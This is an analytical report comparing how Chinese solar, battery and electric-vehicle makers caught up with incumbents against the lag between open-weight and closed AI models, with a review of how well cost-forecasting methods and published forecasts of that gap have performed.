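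Nahm agrees that the central government acted late, introducing its first national subsidy for solar power in 2009, but he gives local governments a larger role. They offered land, tax breaks and loan guarantees because officials won promotion through local growth. When European demand collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, state-owned banks kept lending to manufacturers, even though the manufacturers' factories were running at under half of capacity by 2011. Trina Solar broke the terms of its loans in 2011 and 2012, and the banks waived the breaches. Judging by these dates, state money beyond Wuxi's first $6 million did little to help Chinese companies catch up in 2007, but it did a lot to keep them expanding through a slump that might have stopped them.

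The extra factories lowered prices and pushed competitors out of the market. Between 2010 and 2015, the price of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, fell by more than 70% as Chinese capacity grew, and American, German and Japanese suppliers lost share. Chinese companies failed too, including Suntech, whose main operating unit filed for bankruptcy in March 2013, according to ChinaFile's *The Sun Kings*. The rest of the industry kept growing. The United States began imposing tariffs around that time, and Chinese manufacturers moved some assembly to Southeast Asia.

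Chinese companies led the solar market long before they took the records for efficiency, the share of sunlight a cell turns into electricity. Most of the records in the table come from the International Energy Agency's report on China, *Tracking Clean Energy Innovation*, and the last comes from LONGi (2026), the Chinese company that set it.

| Year | Event | Years after 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Suntech's first line starts production | 1 |
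| 2007 | China is the largest cell producer, and its mass-produced cells match competitors' | 6 |
| 2011 | China makes 60% of the world's panels | 10 |
| 2014 | Trina Solar takes the record for multicrystalline silicon cells with 20.8%; a German institute had held it since 2004 with 20.3% | 13 |
| 2021 | LONGi sets a record of 26.3% for a type of single-crystal silicon cell | 20 |
| 2026 | LONGi reaches 35.5% with a cell that adds a layer of perovskite, a newer material, to silicon | 25 |

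Chinese solar companies led in volume for several years before they led in technology, though the exact interval is less clear. Suntech broke a 15-year-old efficiency record for whole panels before 2014, according to MIT Technology Review, so the lead in panels had started to move by then. Some of the records that the IEA counts as Chinese were also bought. The Chinese company Hanergy acquired Alta Devices, an American company that already held the record for gallium-arsenide cells, in 2013.

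China now has about 85% of the world's manufacturing capacity across the solar supply chain and 95% for wafers, the thin slices of silicon used to make solar cells, according to pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026).

### Batteries

Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991. Japanese-style cylindrical cells powered the first lithium-ion electric cars, from a Nissan in 1997 to the Tesla Roadster in 2008, according to IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Korean companies grew next, with flat pouch cells suited to smartphones, and Chinese companies grew as the electric car market did.

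Chinese battery makers caught up largely with lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a battery material that John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas described in 1997. LFP needs no nickel or cobalt, which makes it cheaper, but it stores less energy per kilogram. Japanese and Korean companies mostly chose nickel-based materials for cars because drivers wanted range. The holders of the main LFP patents let Chinese manufacturers use the material without fees in batteries sold inside China. Chinese companies could therefore gain experience at home while the patents discouraged exports, and they were far ahead in making LFP cells when the patents expired in 2022.

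The government protected the home market as well. From 2015 to 2019, electric vehicles in practice qualified for purchase subsidies only if their batteries came from suppliers on an approved list, which left out the big Korean and Japanese companies. CATL, founded in 2011, became the largest maker of electric-car batteries in 2017. Its main Chinese rival, BYD, started in 1995 as a maker of rechargeable batteries for small electronics and now uses its own cells in its cars.

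Better pack design made up for much of the low energy density of lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries. Conventional packs group cells into modules. Newer designs leave out the modules, so cells make up more of the pack. By 2025, LFP had over 55% of the electric-vehicle battery market. LFP packs cost over 40% less per unit of energy than the main nickel-based type, although the IEA attributes part of that difference to stationary storage, which can use less energy-dense cells.

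Chinese companies supplied almost 75% of the batteries in electric cars worldwide in 2025. CATL's revenue was about 40% higher than the combined revenue of Panasonic's battery business and the three big Korean makers. In 2022, battery packs in China were 20% cheaper than in North America and 25% cheaper than in Europe. By 2025, the gaps had grown to 30% and 35%.

That lead depends heavily on know-how. Manufacturing efficiency and automation account for over 40% of China's cost advantage over Europe in batteries, according to the IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks*. In solar wafers and polysilicon, energy and labour account for 65% of the gap, and other countries with cheap labour and electricity can match those costs more easily. PV Tech's *IRENA* reports that a panel made entirely in Vietnam costs $0.18 a watt, the same as a Chinese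 one, compared with $0.284 for one made entirely in Germany.

### Electric vehicles

For decades, China tried to learn from foreign companies how to build combustion cars. From 1994, foreign carmakers could manufacture in China only through joint ventures in which they owned no more than half. The policy brought modern factories, but foreign brands continued to dominate the Chinese market.

Electric cars need batteries, motors and software in place of engines and gearboxes, so much of the old expertise counts for less. The clearest evidence comes from Chinese trucks, because the old and new manufacturers work under broadly the same national policies. In 2025, the five largest makers of conventional trucks had nearly 90% of the overall Chinese truck market but less than half of electric truck sales, according to the manufacturing chapter of the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. New entrants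 that had never sold a combustion truck took almost 30% of electric truck sales.

Established carmakers have also been slow abroad. Toyota, Hyundai and other incumbents have factories in Southeast Asia that can build 1.2 million cars a year, but they made fewer than 2,500 electric cars there in 2025. This could be the incumbent trap or a sensible decision to keep earning from combustion cars while they still sell. Lee and Malerba point out that the two are hard to tell apart at the time.

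Helveston, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Institutional complementarities* that local and national rules in China had combined, largely by accident, to encourage companies to try a variety of electric vehicle designs in protected regional markets. They thought the industry might have to consolidate before any of these designs could sell more widely. A price war has since reduced carmakers' margins and pushed them to export.

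In 2025, electric cars made up more than half of car sales in China for the first time, according to the IEA. Chinese companies made 60% of the electric cars sold worldwide, while European and North American companies made about 15% each (IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* (2026)). Chinese brands' share of the Chinese-made electric cars sold abroad rose from less than two in five in 2021 to four in five in 2025. Foreign companies such as Tesla made the rest in their Chinese factories.

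It is harder to measure whether Chinese companies also lead in car technology, because cars have no equivalent of a solar cell's efficiency record. Patents suggest that they advanced quickly from a low base. Chinese inventors filed eight times as many international patents on electric vehicles in 2018 and 2019 as they had ten years earlier, but they still accounted for only 11% of the world total in 2019.

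Europe is now borrowing the follower's methods. A law proposed in March 2026 would apply to large investments in electric vehicles and batteries from any country with over 40% of world capacity. Investors would have to meet at least four of six conditions, such as forming a joint venture with a European partner and licensing their know-how.

### Followers that stayed behind

Memory chips are Lee and Malerba's main example of "persistent leadership". Samsung, once a follower, has led the industry since the late 1990s because it developed each new generation before its challengers. Lee and Malerba suggest that persistent leadership is more likely when each generation builds on the last, when entry is very expensive and when the product is a component rather than a consumer good.

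The most advanced processors are an even clearer case. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, began in 2000, a year before Suntech. By 2022 it was making 7-nanometre chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC had put into volume production in 2018. TSMC started producing 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022, putting it two generations ahead. Like the solar companies, SMIC had state backing, engineers with foreign experience and a huge home market, but it could not buy the best tools. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has prevented it from shipping them to China since 2019.

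Money and access to equipment have not always been enough for American and European battery makers either. In the United States in 2025, North American companies, excluding joint ventures with Asian companies, owned over 35% of battery capacity but made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold that year. The IEA says most new plants take more than five years to approach their planned output. Northvolt, the Swedish company that was Europe's main hope for a home-grown battery industry, went bankrupt. Much of the know-how lies in running a factory well, so a newcomer cannot buy all of it with the machines.

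These cases are a poor basis for estimating a typical catch-up time, because researchers have mostly studied industries in which leadership changed, so failures are under-represented. Binz (2020) compared four Chinese industries and found that early leadership changes happened at significantly different speeds. Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017), in *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership*, ran simulations in which the latecomer won, failed or shared the lead depending on the size of the technological break, how locked into old methods incumbents were and how capable they were at the start.

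### Copying, state support and price wars in AI

As in solar, knowledge in AI moves with people who change jobs. Distillation also lets open-weight developers buy part of the leader's know-how, as solar companies did when they bought turnkey lines. However, Centrotherm wanted Chinese customers, while Anthropic and OpenAI try to detect and block anyone who distils their models. Distillation also doesn't provide the equipment needed for training.

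Chinese solar companies bought foreign machinery freely for about a decade before Beijing's 2012 plan asked for 80% of it to come from Chinese suppliers by 2015. But Chinese AI developers can't freely buy the best chips, which puts them closer to the position of the chipmaker SMIC than to that of the solar company Suntech. They are still much better off than SMIC because they can rent restricted chips abroad, and a model trained on more of the weaker chips can still be good. This fits a gap of months in AI, compared with about four years for SMIC in 2022.

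Judging by solar, state support would probably matter most in a slump. If investors stopped funding AI in 2027, a follower with patient state-owned lenders could keep training while its competitors cut back. Z.ai and Moonshot haven't needed that kind of rescue so far. As with the early solar companies, Z.ai's most visible funding has come from a stock market listing. Suntech's bankruptcy suggests that the failure of one open-weight developer would have little effect on the gap if several others were close behind it.

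Governments can become less willing to share technology once their companies lead. China introduced export controls on key battery components in 2023. In October 2025 it announced wider controls that would also have covered production machinery and know-how, but then paused them for a year. Its October 2026 proposal to restrict exports of AI technology, including large models, follows the same pattern. Open-weight developers could therefore become less likely to publish weights just as they reach the frontier, which would keep the gap from closing completely.

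The price wars in clean technology and AI have less in common. In 2024, the world could make more than twice as many solar panels as it needed and more than three times as many battery cells, according to IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025* (2026). Panel prices have fallen by about 50% since 2023 and battery pack prices by 30% (IEA's *Recent trends*). Open-weight models are also much cheaper than closed ones, but the companies behind them are short of computing capacity. DeepSeek and Z.ai raised their prices in 2026, which solar manufacturers with half-empty factories could not have done. Low prices may still reduce the closed developers' income, but so far AI has no oversupply that would force them out of the market.

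### Changes of technology in AI

Followers overtook the leaders in electric cars and LFP batteries because the leaders were slow to switch. The nearest equivalent in AI is the reasoning model, which brought open-weight models closer to closed ones for a while. But a leader introduced the new method and other leaders adopted it within weeks or months, so they weren't stuck with an older technology. This is more like Samsung introducing each new generation of memory chips than Toyota hesitating over electric cars.

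Lee and Malerba distinguish latecomers that follow the leader's technical path at lower cost from those that skip stages or take a different path. They associate the first strategy with gradual catch-up and the others with moving ahead. Open-weight developers mostly follow the leaders' path, training similar language models and comparing them on the same benchmarks. By this theory, they should stay close behind without passing the leaders, unless a new method makes the leaders' compute or experience less valuable. A forecaster could reasonably watch for a training method that needs far less compute and that the leaders have reason to adopt slowly. The leaders would have little reason to delay if the method also worked with more compute.

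### What is different about AI

Solar and battery companies had to build factories to increase supply, and a battery plant takes years to run well. Anyone can copy an open-weight model's files at almost no cost, so a new model can spread around the world within days of its release, which makes it much easier for followers to win users. Open-weight models went from a small share to over half of the traffic through Vercel's gateway in eight months, while Chinese solar companies took about ten years to go from almost nothing to 60% of world panel production. Traffic through one gateway is a much narrower measure than world production, but the difference in speed is large.

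Chinese companies learned to make solar panels and batteries more cheaply as they produced more of them. Free copying also weakens this advantage for developers of open-weight models, because when others host a model, its developer may learn little from that use and earn nothing from it.

Solar and AI buyers also judge products differently. A solar farm needs cheap electricity, so a slightly less efficient panel can win if it costs much less. Some AI customers buy on price, but others need the strongest model available, especially for hard research or for finding security flaws before attackers do. The solar history suggests that open-weight models could handle most everyday use while closed models stay ahead at the frontier. Use and the capability gap should be forecast separately, and China passing Japan in output in 2007 is relevant only to forecasts of use.

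Even the efficiency records are a poor guide to how quickly followers catch up in capability, because solar's frontier was moving slowly, which made it easier to approach. The record for multicrystalline cells rose by only half a percentage point between 2004 and Trina's success in 2014. Cells with a single light-absorbing layer have a theoretical limit of 33.7%, which makes further gains harder. The closed frontier in AI is still moving quickly, and nobody has found a comparable ceiling on general ability. Followers are more likely to catch up as they did in solar on individual benchmarks that have a maximum score.

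These histories are least useful for forecasting what happens if AI leaders use their own models to speed up their research. Solar panels, batteries and cars do not help design their successors, so no manufacturer gained that kind of advantage. The closest precedent is memory chips, where each generation built on the one before and the leader kept its place for decades. If AI models come to do much more of the leaders' research than of the followers', forecasts should give more weight to memory chips than to solar panels.

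## How well forecasts of solar and battery progress have done

Price records and published forecasts for solar panels and batteries go back decades, so researchers can check which forecasting methods worked. Simple extrapolations of past costs did better than most expert forecasts. These extrapolations predict how fast a whole technology improves, but the lag between open-weight and closed AI models depends on the difference between two rates of improvement, which is much harder to forecast.

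### Wright's law and Moore's law

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. Under this law, the cost of making one unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

Unit cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−w).

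Moore's law is Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters use a generalised version in which a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, however many units companies make.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues fitted Wright's law and Moore's law to 41 years of solar panel prices. The Wright's law exponent, w, was 0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 1 − 2^(−0.38), or 23%. Cumulative production grew by about 37% a year, doubling every 2.2 years, so Wright's law implies that prices fell by about 11% a year. Fitting Moore's law directly to the prices also gave 11%.

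The two laws agree whenever production grows by a steady percentage, as it does for most technologies. They disagree when that growth rate changes. If companies stopped making solar panels, Moore's law would still predict falling costs, while Wright's law would predict no further change. Wright's law is therefore more useful for deciding whether to subsidise a technology, provided that production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. Lower prices also increase sales, so some of the causation could run the other way.

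The rates differ widely between technologies. The table converts some of Lafond and colleagues' estimates into percentages.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Fall in cost per doubling of production | Typical yearly deviation from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 44% | 24% |
| Solar panels | 11% | 23% | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 13% | 8% |

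For aluminium, the typical deviation is almost four times the yearly trend, so a few years of prices could easily suggest that costs are rising.

### Tests on past data

To backtest a law, researchers choose a past year, fit the law only to data from before that year, and compare its forecasts with later data. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. A more complicated law that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it.

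Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The expected error was a factor of two in either direction for 2020 and a factor of about five for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They tested Moore's law on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts, each based on only six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. They assumed that costs follow a random walk with a trend, which means that each year's change is the average change plus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shock. If K is the typical size of a shock and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, the expected squared error T years ahead is:

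K² × (T + T²/m)

The first term, T, comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second term, T²/m, comes from misjudging the trend. This second term grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as the record gets longer.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because years of fast and slow progress tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at almost every horizon. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

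Farmer and Lafond included only technologies whose costs had clearly been falling. They left out 13 others, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Their test therefore shows that established trends tend to continue, but it is little evidence of whether a new technology will have a steady trend.

The solar forecast started from a price of 82 cents a watt in 2013 and assumed a fall of about 10% a year. Its central estimate for 2030 is about 15 cents in 2013 money, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. For 2025, the central estimate is about 33 cents in current money, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 15 to 75 cents. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) puts the cost of a Chinese panel at 18 cents a watt. Prices therefore fell faster than the central forecast but stayed within that range, so the result doesn't discredit the method.

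Lafond and colleagues later backtested both laws on 51 technologies and found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's, even though they gave Wright's law the actual future production figures. A forecaster would have to estimate those figures, so Moore's law is usually the better choice for predicting the cost in a given year.

### Expert forecasts of cost

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared expert forecasts with simple trends for six energy technologies. It checked forecasts made up to ten years in advance against 2019 costs. The ranges from Wright's law and Moore's law contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were generally narrower. The laws' central forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

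Both approaches were too pessimistic. Their central forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The same policies and market forces affected the whole energy sector in that decade, so this is weaker evidence than five independent misses would be. It does show that a method can perform well on average across many technologies and still be wrong in the same direction for a group of related ones.

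Experts sometimes overestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Forecasts of solar costs were instead too high. In *A Decade of Transformation*, a video from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the researcher Ryan Wiser recalls a forecast from ten years earlier that large American solar projects would cost about $2,500 per kilowatt in 2050. They cost $1,000 per kilowatt in 2022.

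*Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies containing more than 150 scenarios and concluded that newer projections have improved but are still too pessimistic. Most of the costs projected for 2050 were close to what buyers already paid, and those for large American solar plants were 30% above current costs. Most studies assumed that the fall in investment costs would level off after 2030, but actual costs showed no sign of this.

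Experts may do better when researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed, then used the answers to estimate its learning rate. The resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. In AI, someone who can't say how far open-weight models will lag closed ones next year might still judge well whether a particular developer has enough chips for a larger training run.

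Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied the tested methods to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (which use electricity to make hydrogen). They forecast a range of costs for each of three scenarios of how much the world builds. They found that a fast transition to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even without counting the benefits for the climate. This finding assumes that producing more of a technology makes it cheaper, which the backtests can't establish.

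### The International Energy Agency's solar projections

The 2010 edition of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, an annual set of scenarios of future energy use, projected 180 gigawatts of solar panels for 2024. The world passed that figure in January 2015, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. By the end of 2025, the total was about 2,800 gigawatts, more than 600 of them added that year (PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*). That means the 2024 total was about 2,200 gigawatts, 12 times the projection.

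The agency repeated the mistake for years. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions. Each edition projected that the yearly number of installations would stay roughly at its latest level, while actual installations grew rapidly.

One reason solar projections were too low is that agencies build their baselines on existing policies, as Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* explains, while governments kept adding support for renewable energy. The IEA's scenarios show what would happen under stated conditions, so they aren't strictly forecasts, although many readers treat them that way. Another reason is that solar was a small, fast-growing part of a large energy system. A study of every edition of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that projections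 of total energy demand were largely accurate but those for solar were far too low.

Extrapolating growth in production can be just as misleading. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth continued. They warned that production is less likely than cost to keep changing at a steady percentage rate. Their extrapolation will be far too high, because all renewables, including hydropower, supplied only a third of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. Forecasts that use Wright's law share this problem because they depend on an estimate of future production.

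Projections for renewables have sometimes been too high. *Resources*, the magazine of Resources for the Future, reviewed projections from three earlier decades for five renewable technologies and attributed the technologies' lack of commercial success largely to changes unrelated to the technologies themselves. More recently, the IEA cut its forecast of renewable growth between 2025 and 2030 by 5%, or 248 gigawatts, from the previous year's, according to Argus Media. The forecast for the United States fell by almost half after the government phased out tax credits and restricted building on federal land (PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*). The IEA now expects about 140 gigawatts less American solar capacity by 2030 than it did a year earlier.

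The IEA has revised its older forecast, but that forecast could still turn out to be right. The newer scenarios may again be too low. pv magazine reports that, in the 2025 *World Energy Outlook*, solar additions average 540 gigawatts a year to 2035, and under current policies they stay at about the 2024 level. Actual additions in 2025 were already higher, at over 600 gigawatts, but one year is weak evidence about a decade.

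### Batteries and electric vehicles

Battery prices fell by 20% a year over the past decade and solar prices by 14%, according to Woodwell Climate (2026), which used IRENA's data. Experts expected much slower progress for batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, in which battery packs reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024.

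The same paper estimates that battery prices fall by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, that production grows by 60% a year, and that packs will cost $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. A fall from $100 to $27 takes only four doublings, or about six years at 60% growth. If both trends continued until 2050, a pack would cost about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than its raw materials. The $27 figure therefore makes sense only if production growth slows sharply. Even if the estimated relationship between production and price is exactly right, the forecast could be wrong by a factor of almost 100, depending on how long production is assumed to keep growing.

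Forecasts of electric car sales have been less reliable than forecasts of battery cost. In 2011, President Obama set a goal of a million electric vehicles on American roads by 2015, and the Department of Energy thought carmakers' production plans were enough to reach it. The country reached a million in 2018. In 2020, China's government planned for electric cars to make up about 20% of new car sales in 2025, but the actual share was more than half. Plans for new battery factories in Europe and North America have been too optimistic, as Northvolt's bankruptcy showed.

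*Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* gives two reasons why the uptake of electric vehicles, heat pumps and solar panels is hard to project. Uptake depends on many non-technical factors that vary between countries, and the records are often short. Forecasting the lag of open-weight AI is hard for a similar reason, since the lag depends partly on whether companies decide to publish their weights.

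### The error of a difference

Each of these tests covers the progress of a single technology. Predicting when one technology will overtake another requires estimating two trends, and errors in both affect the answer.

Farmer and Lafond compared solar panels with an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper on average. If solar prices fell by 10% a year, solar would catch up in 11 years, in 2024. If the rival's price were as volatile as solar's, their formula would give solar an 18% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after 11 years and only 71% after 20 years. The forecast is this uncertain even though solar had a 33-year record and a fast, steady trend, and the rival wasn't improving.

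Two AI records that rise at similar speeds are harder to forecast. If the closed record's yearly shocks have a typical size K_c, the open-weight record's have a typical size K_o, and the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of the gap T years ahead is:

(K_c² + K_o²) × (T + T²/m)

The gap can be small, but the error in forecasting it combines the errors in forecasting both records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both records rise by 15 points a year, the open-weight record is 8 points behind, and each record has typical shocks of 3 points a year. The forecaster has three years of data and knows the size of the shocks.

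| Years ahead | Rise in each record | Typical error in each record | Expected gap | Typical error in the gap | Error in the gap, as months of lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points | 3.5 points | 8 points | 4.9 points | 3.9 |
| 2 | 30 points | 5.5 points | 8 points | 7.7 points | 6.2 |
| 3 | 45 points | 7.3 points | 8 points | 10.4 points | 8.3 |

Two years ahead, the forecast of each record is quite good, with an error of 18% of the expected rise, but the error in the gap between the records is almost as large as the gap itself. The forecaster expects a lag of 6.4 months, give or take 6.2, so the lag could be a year or there could be none at all.

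Shocks of 3 points may also be too small. Among Farmer and Lafond's technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks, and the typical shock was about three-quarters of the yearly improvement. If that ratio held here, the shocks would be about 11 points. The ratio comes from the logarithms of costs, so it is only a rough guide to points on an AI index.

The gap is easier to forecast in one respect, because many shocks affect both the open and closed records. AI developers copy one another and buy similar chips, so a discovery or a shortage tends to move both records, and its effects largely cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. If the yearly shocks had a correlation of 0.8, the error in the gap after two years would fall from 7.7 points to 3.5. A forecaster who underestimated AI progress in general, as experts did with solar, could therefore still be right about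 the gap. Studying how the gap itself has changed is better than forecasting the two records separately and assuming their errors are independent.

The methods also differ in what they assume about learning. *The structure of technological learning* found that cost projections for electrolysers changed materially depending on whether forecasters assumed that manufacturers learned from everyone's production or mainly from their own, even with the same learning rate. This assumption has little effect on a forecast of the industry's average cost if production grows at the same pace everywhere, but it has a large effect on a forecast of the lag between leaders and followers. If followers learn everything the leaders learn, both groups move along the same cost curve. Otherwise, followers with less experience fall further behind.

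### Units and length of record

Cost forecasters can use a fixed unit, which AI forecasters lack. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same product in 2020 as in 1980. Farmer and Lafond contrast this with television sets, which improved so much that the price per set doesn't reflect most of the progress. AI is more like television sets, because a point on an AI capability index changes meaning whenever the index's owner replaces the tests. METR's time horizons come closest to a fixed unit, but few exist for open-weight models.

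Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit had kept the same function and its record covered at least ten years without a break. No measure of the gap between open-weight and closed models would qualify, since the record is only about three years long. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the error in a forecast two years ahead comes almost entirely from future shocks if the forecast is based on 33 years of data. With three years of data, misjudging the trend adds two-thirds as much squared error as the shocks do. Farmer and Lafond also couldn't use fewer than four yearly changes, because estimating the size of the shocks from so few makes the expected squared error infinite.

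If the gap follows a random walk, measuring it every month would improve the estimate of the size of the shocks but not of the trend, which depends only on the first and last measurements. Only a longer record would improve the trend estimate. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to 44 years of transistor counts and then forecast the next four. Every later count fell within their error bands, but they had 11 years of data for each year they forecast. At the same ratio, a forecaster with three years of AI data would look only about three months ahead.

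Forecasters can still use the same procedure: fit a simple trend, test it by forecasting from earlier dates, and set the width of the error band from how far those forecasts missed. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasters who instead use the scatter of past data around a fitted line tend to get bands that are too narrow.

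## Making a forecast of the gap and checking it against past ones

Forecasters can test methods for predicting the gap on past data, as Farmer and Lafond did with Moore's law. They can also check several published forecasts whose dates have passed. The simplest method assumes that open-weight models will take about as long to catch up next time as they did before. It has done about as well as more elaborate methods, although it has often been wrong by months.

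### A constant lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average backward lag at three months. A forecaster who assumed it would stay at three months would have been off by only one month for January to May 2026, when the average was four, though the two averages use different methods. The lag also depends on the skill. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind at working out IKEA furniture assembly from photos.

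Defenders need to know the forward lag, which has been harder to predict. The table shows it on the ECI for ten closed models that set records, leaving out some that barely beat the previous record. Most dates and scores come from data Epoch AI published in May 2026, and the scores for Kimi K3 and Fable 5 come from scaling01. Each model's wait ends when an open-weight model scores strictly higher, and the table counts waits only up to 27 July 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

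| Closed model | Released | ECI | First open-weight model to score higher | Wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.7 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.8 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 145.1 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 122 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 |
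| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | Kimi K3 | 251 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | None yet | More than 172 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | None yet | More than 144 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | None yet | More than 95 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 160 | None yet | More than 48 |

The wait for an open-weight model to pass Gemini 3 Pro could be overstated by up to 41 days, because GLM-5.2 came out in June and may already have passed it.

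A forecaster could have predicted each wait by averaging the waits that had ended by the day the closed model came out. This method would have forecast 130 days for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, whose actual waits were 122 and 286 days. It would have forecast 157 days for both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose actual waits were 256 and 251 days. Three of the four forecasts would have been three to five months too short, partly because the lag grew after DeepSeek-R1 and partly because the average left out waits that were still running, which tend to be longer.

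### A straight line through past lags

In June 2026, a chart of the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was circulating on Twitter. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) added a line of best fit to it. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, doubted the date in the title and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed flat at just under five months. On coding, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other tests they had fallen moderately further behind.

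On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure, which uses the related Progress Index. The straight line was therefore wrong by about three months, and the flat five-month average by about two. The flat average would have been too short a month earlier, when the lag was probably 194 days. Because the lag changes this much between releases, a single date is a weak test of any method.

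The date when such a line reaches zero also depends heavily on the last few releases. In yaroslavvb's series for the same index, the gap peaks at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A line from that peak to the 2.2-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, reaches zero in September 2026. A line from the same peak to the 3.4-month gap for GLM-5.2, released in June, reaches zero in late March 2027. Two months of extra data move the forecast by more than six months. Both lines also start at the highest point on record, so they were almost bound to slope downwards.

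### Separate trends for the leaders and the followers

scaling01 fitted one trend to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones. On the ECI, the Chinese trend reached 161, the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 March 2027, with a 90% band from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. The two trends never crossed. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same method put Chinese models 2.9 months behind and projected that they would overtake American ones in late 2027. The choice of index therefore decided whether Chinese models would ever take the lead.

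The band is probably too narrow. It assumes that Mythos Preview's score is exactly 161, although scaling01's own 90% interval runs from 158 to 166. Moonshot's models were improving by 13.8 ECI points a year, so that eight-point range equals about seven months of progress. The trends are also sensitive to single models. Anthropic's trend was 25 points a year with Mythos Preview and 18.1 without it.

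scaling01 fitted trends to individual developers as well. Moonshot's reached 161 on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai's on 31 December, both about ten weeks before the trend for China as a whole. Since only one developer has to get there, the earlier dates may be the better guide, although choosing the fastest-improving developers after the fact makes them look quicker than they are.

The outcome so far suggests that even these dates were too late. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scores higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are about level on the ECI, with scores of 160 and 161. By that comparison, an open-weight model reached the level of Mythos Preview within 211 days, or seven months, whereas scaling01's main forecast was 11 months. The weights came out three days before the start of the 90% interval for Moonshot, which was 7 November to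 22 February. But the forecast was about the ECI, on which Kimi K3 had a longer lag than on the Progress Index, so it could still turn out to be right.

### Catch-up times by generation

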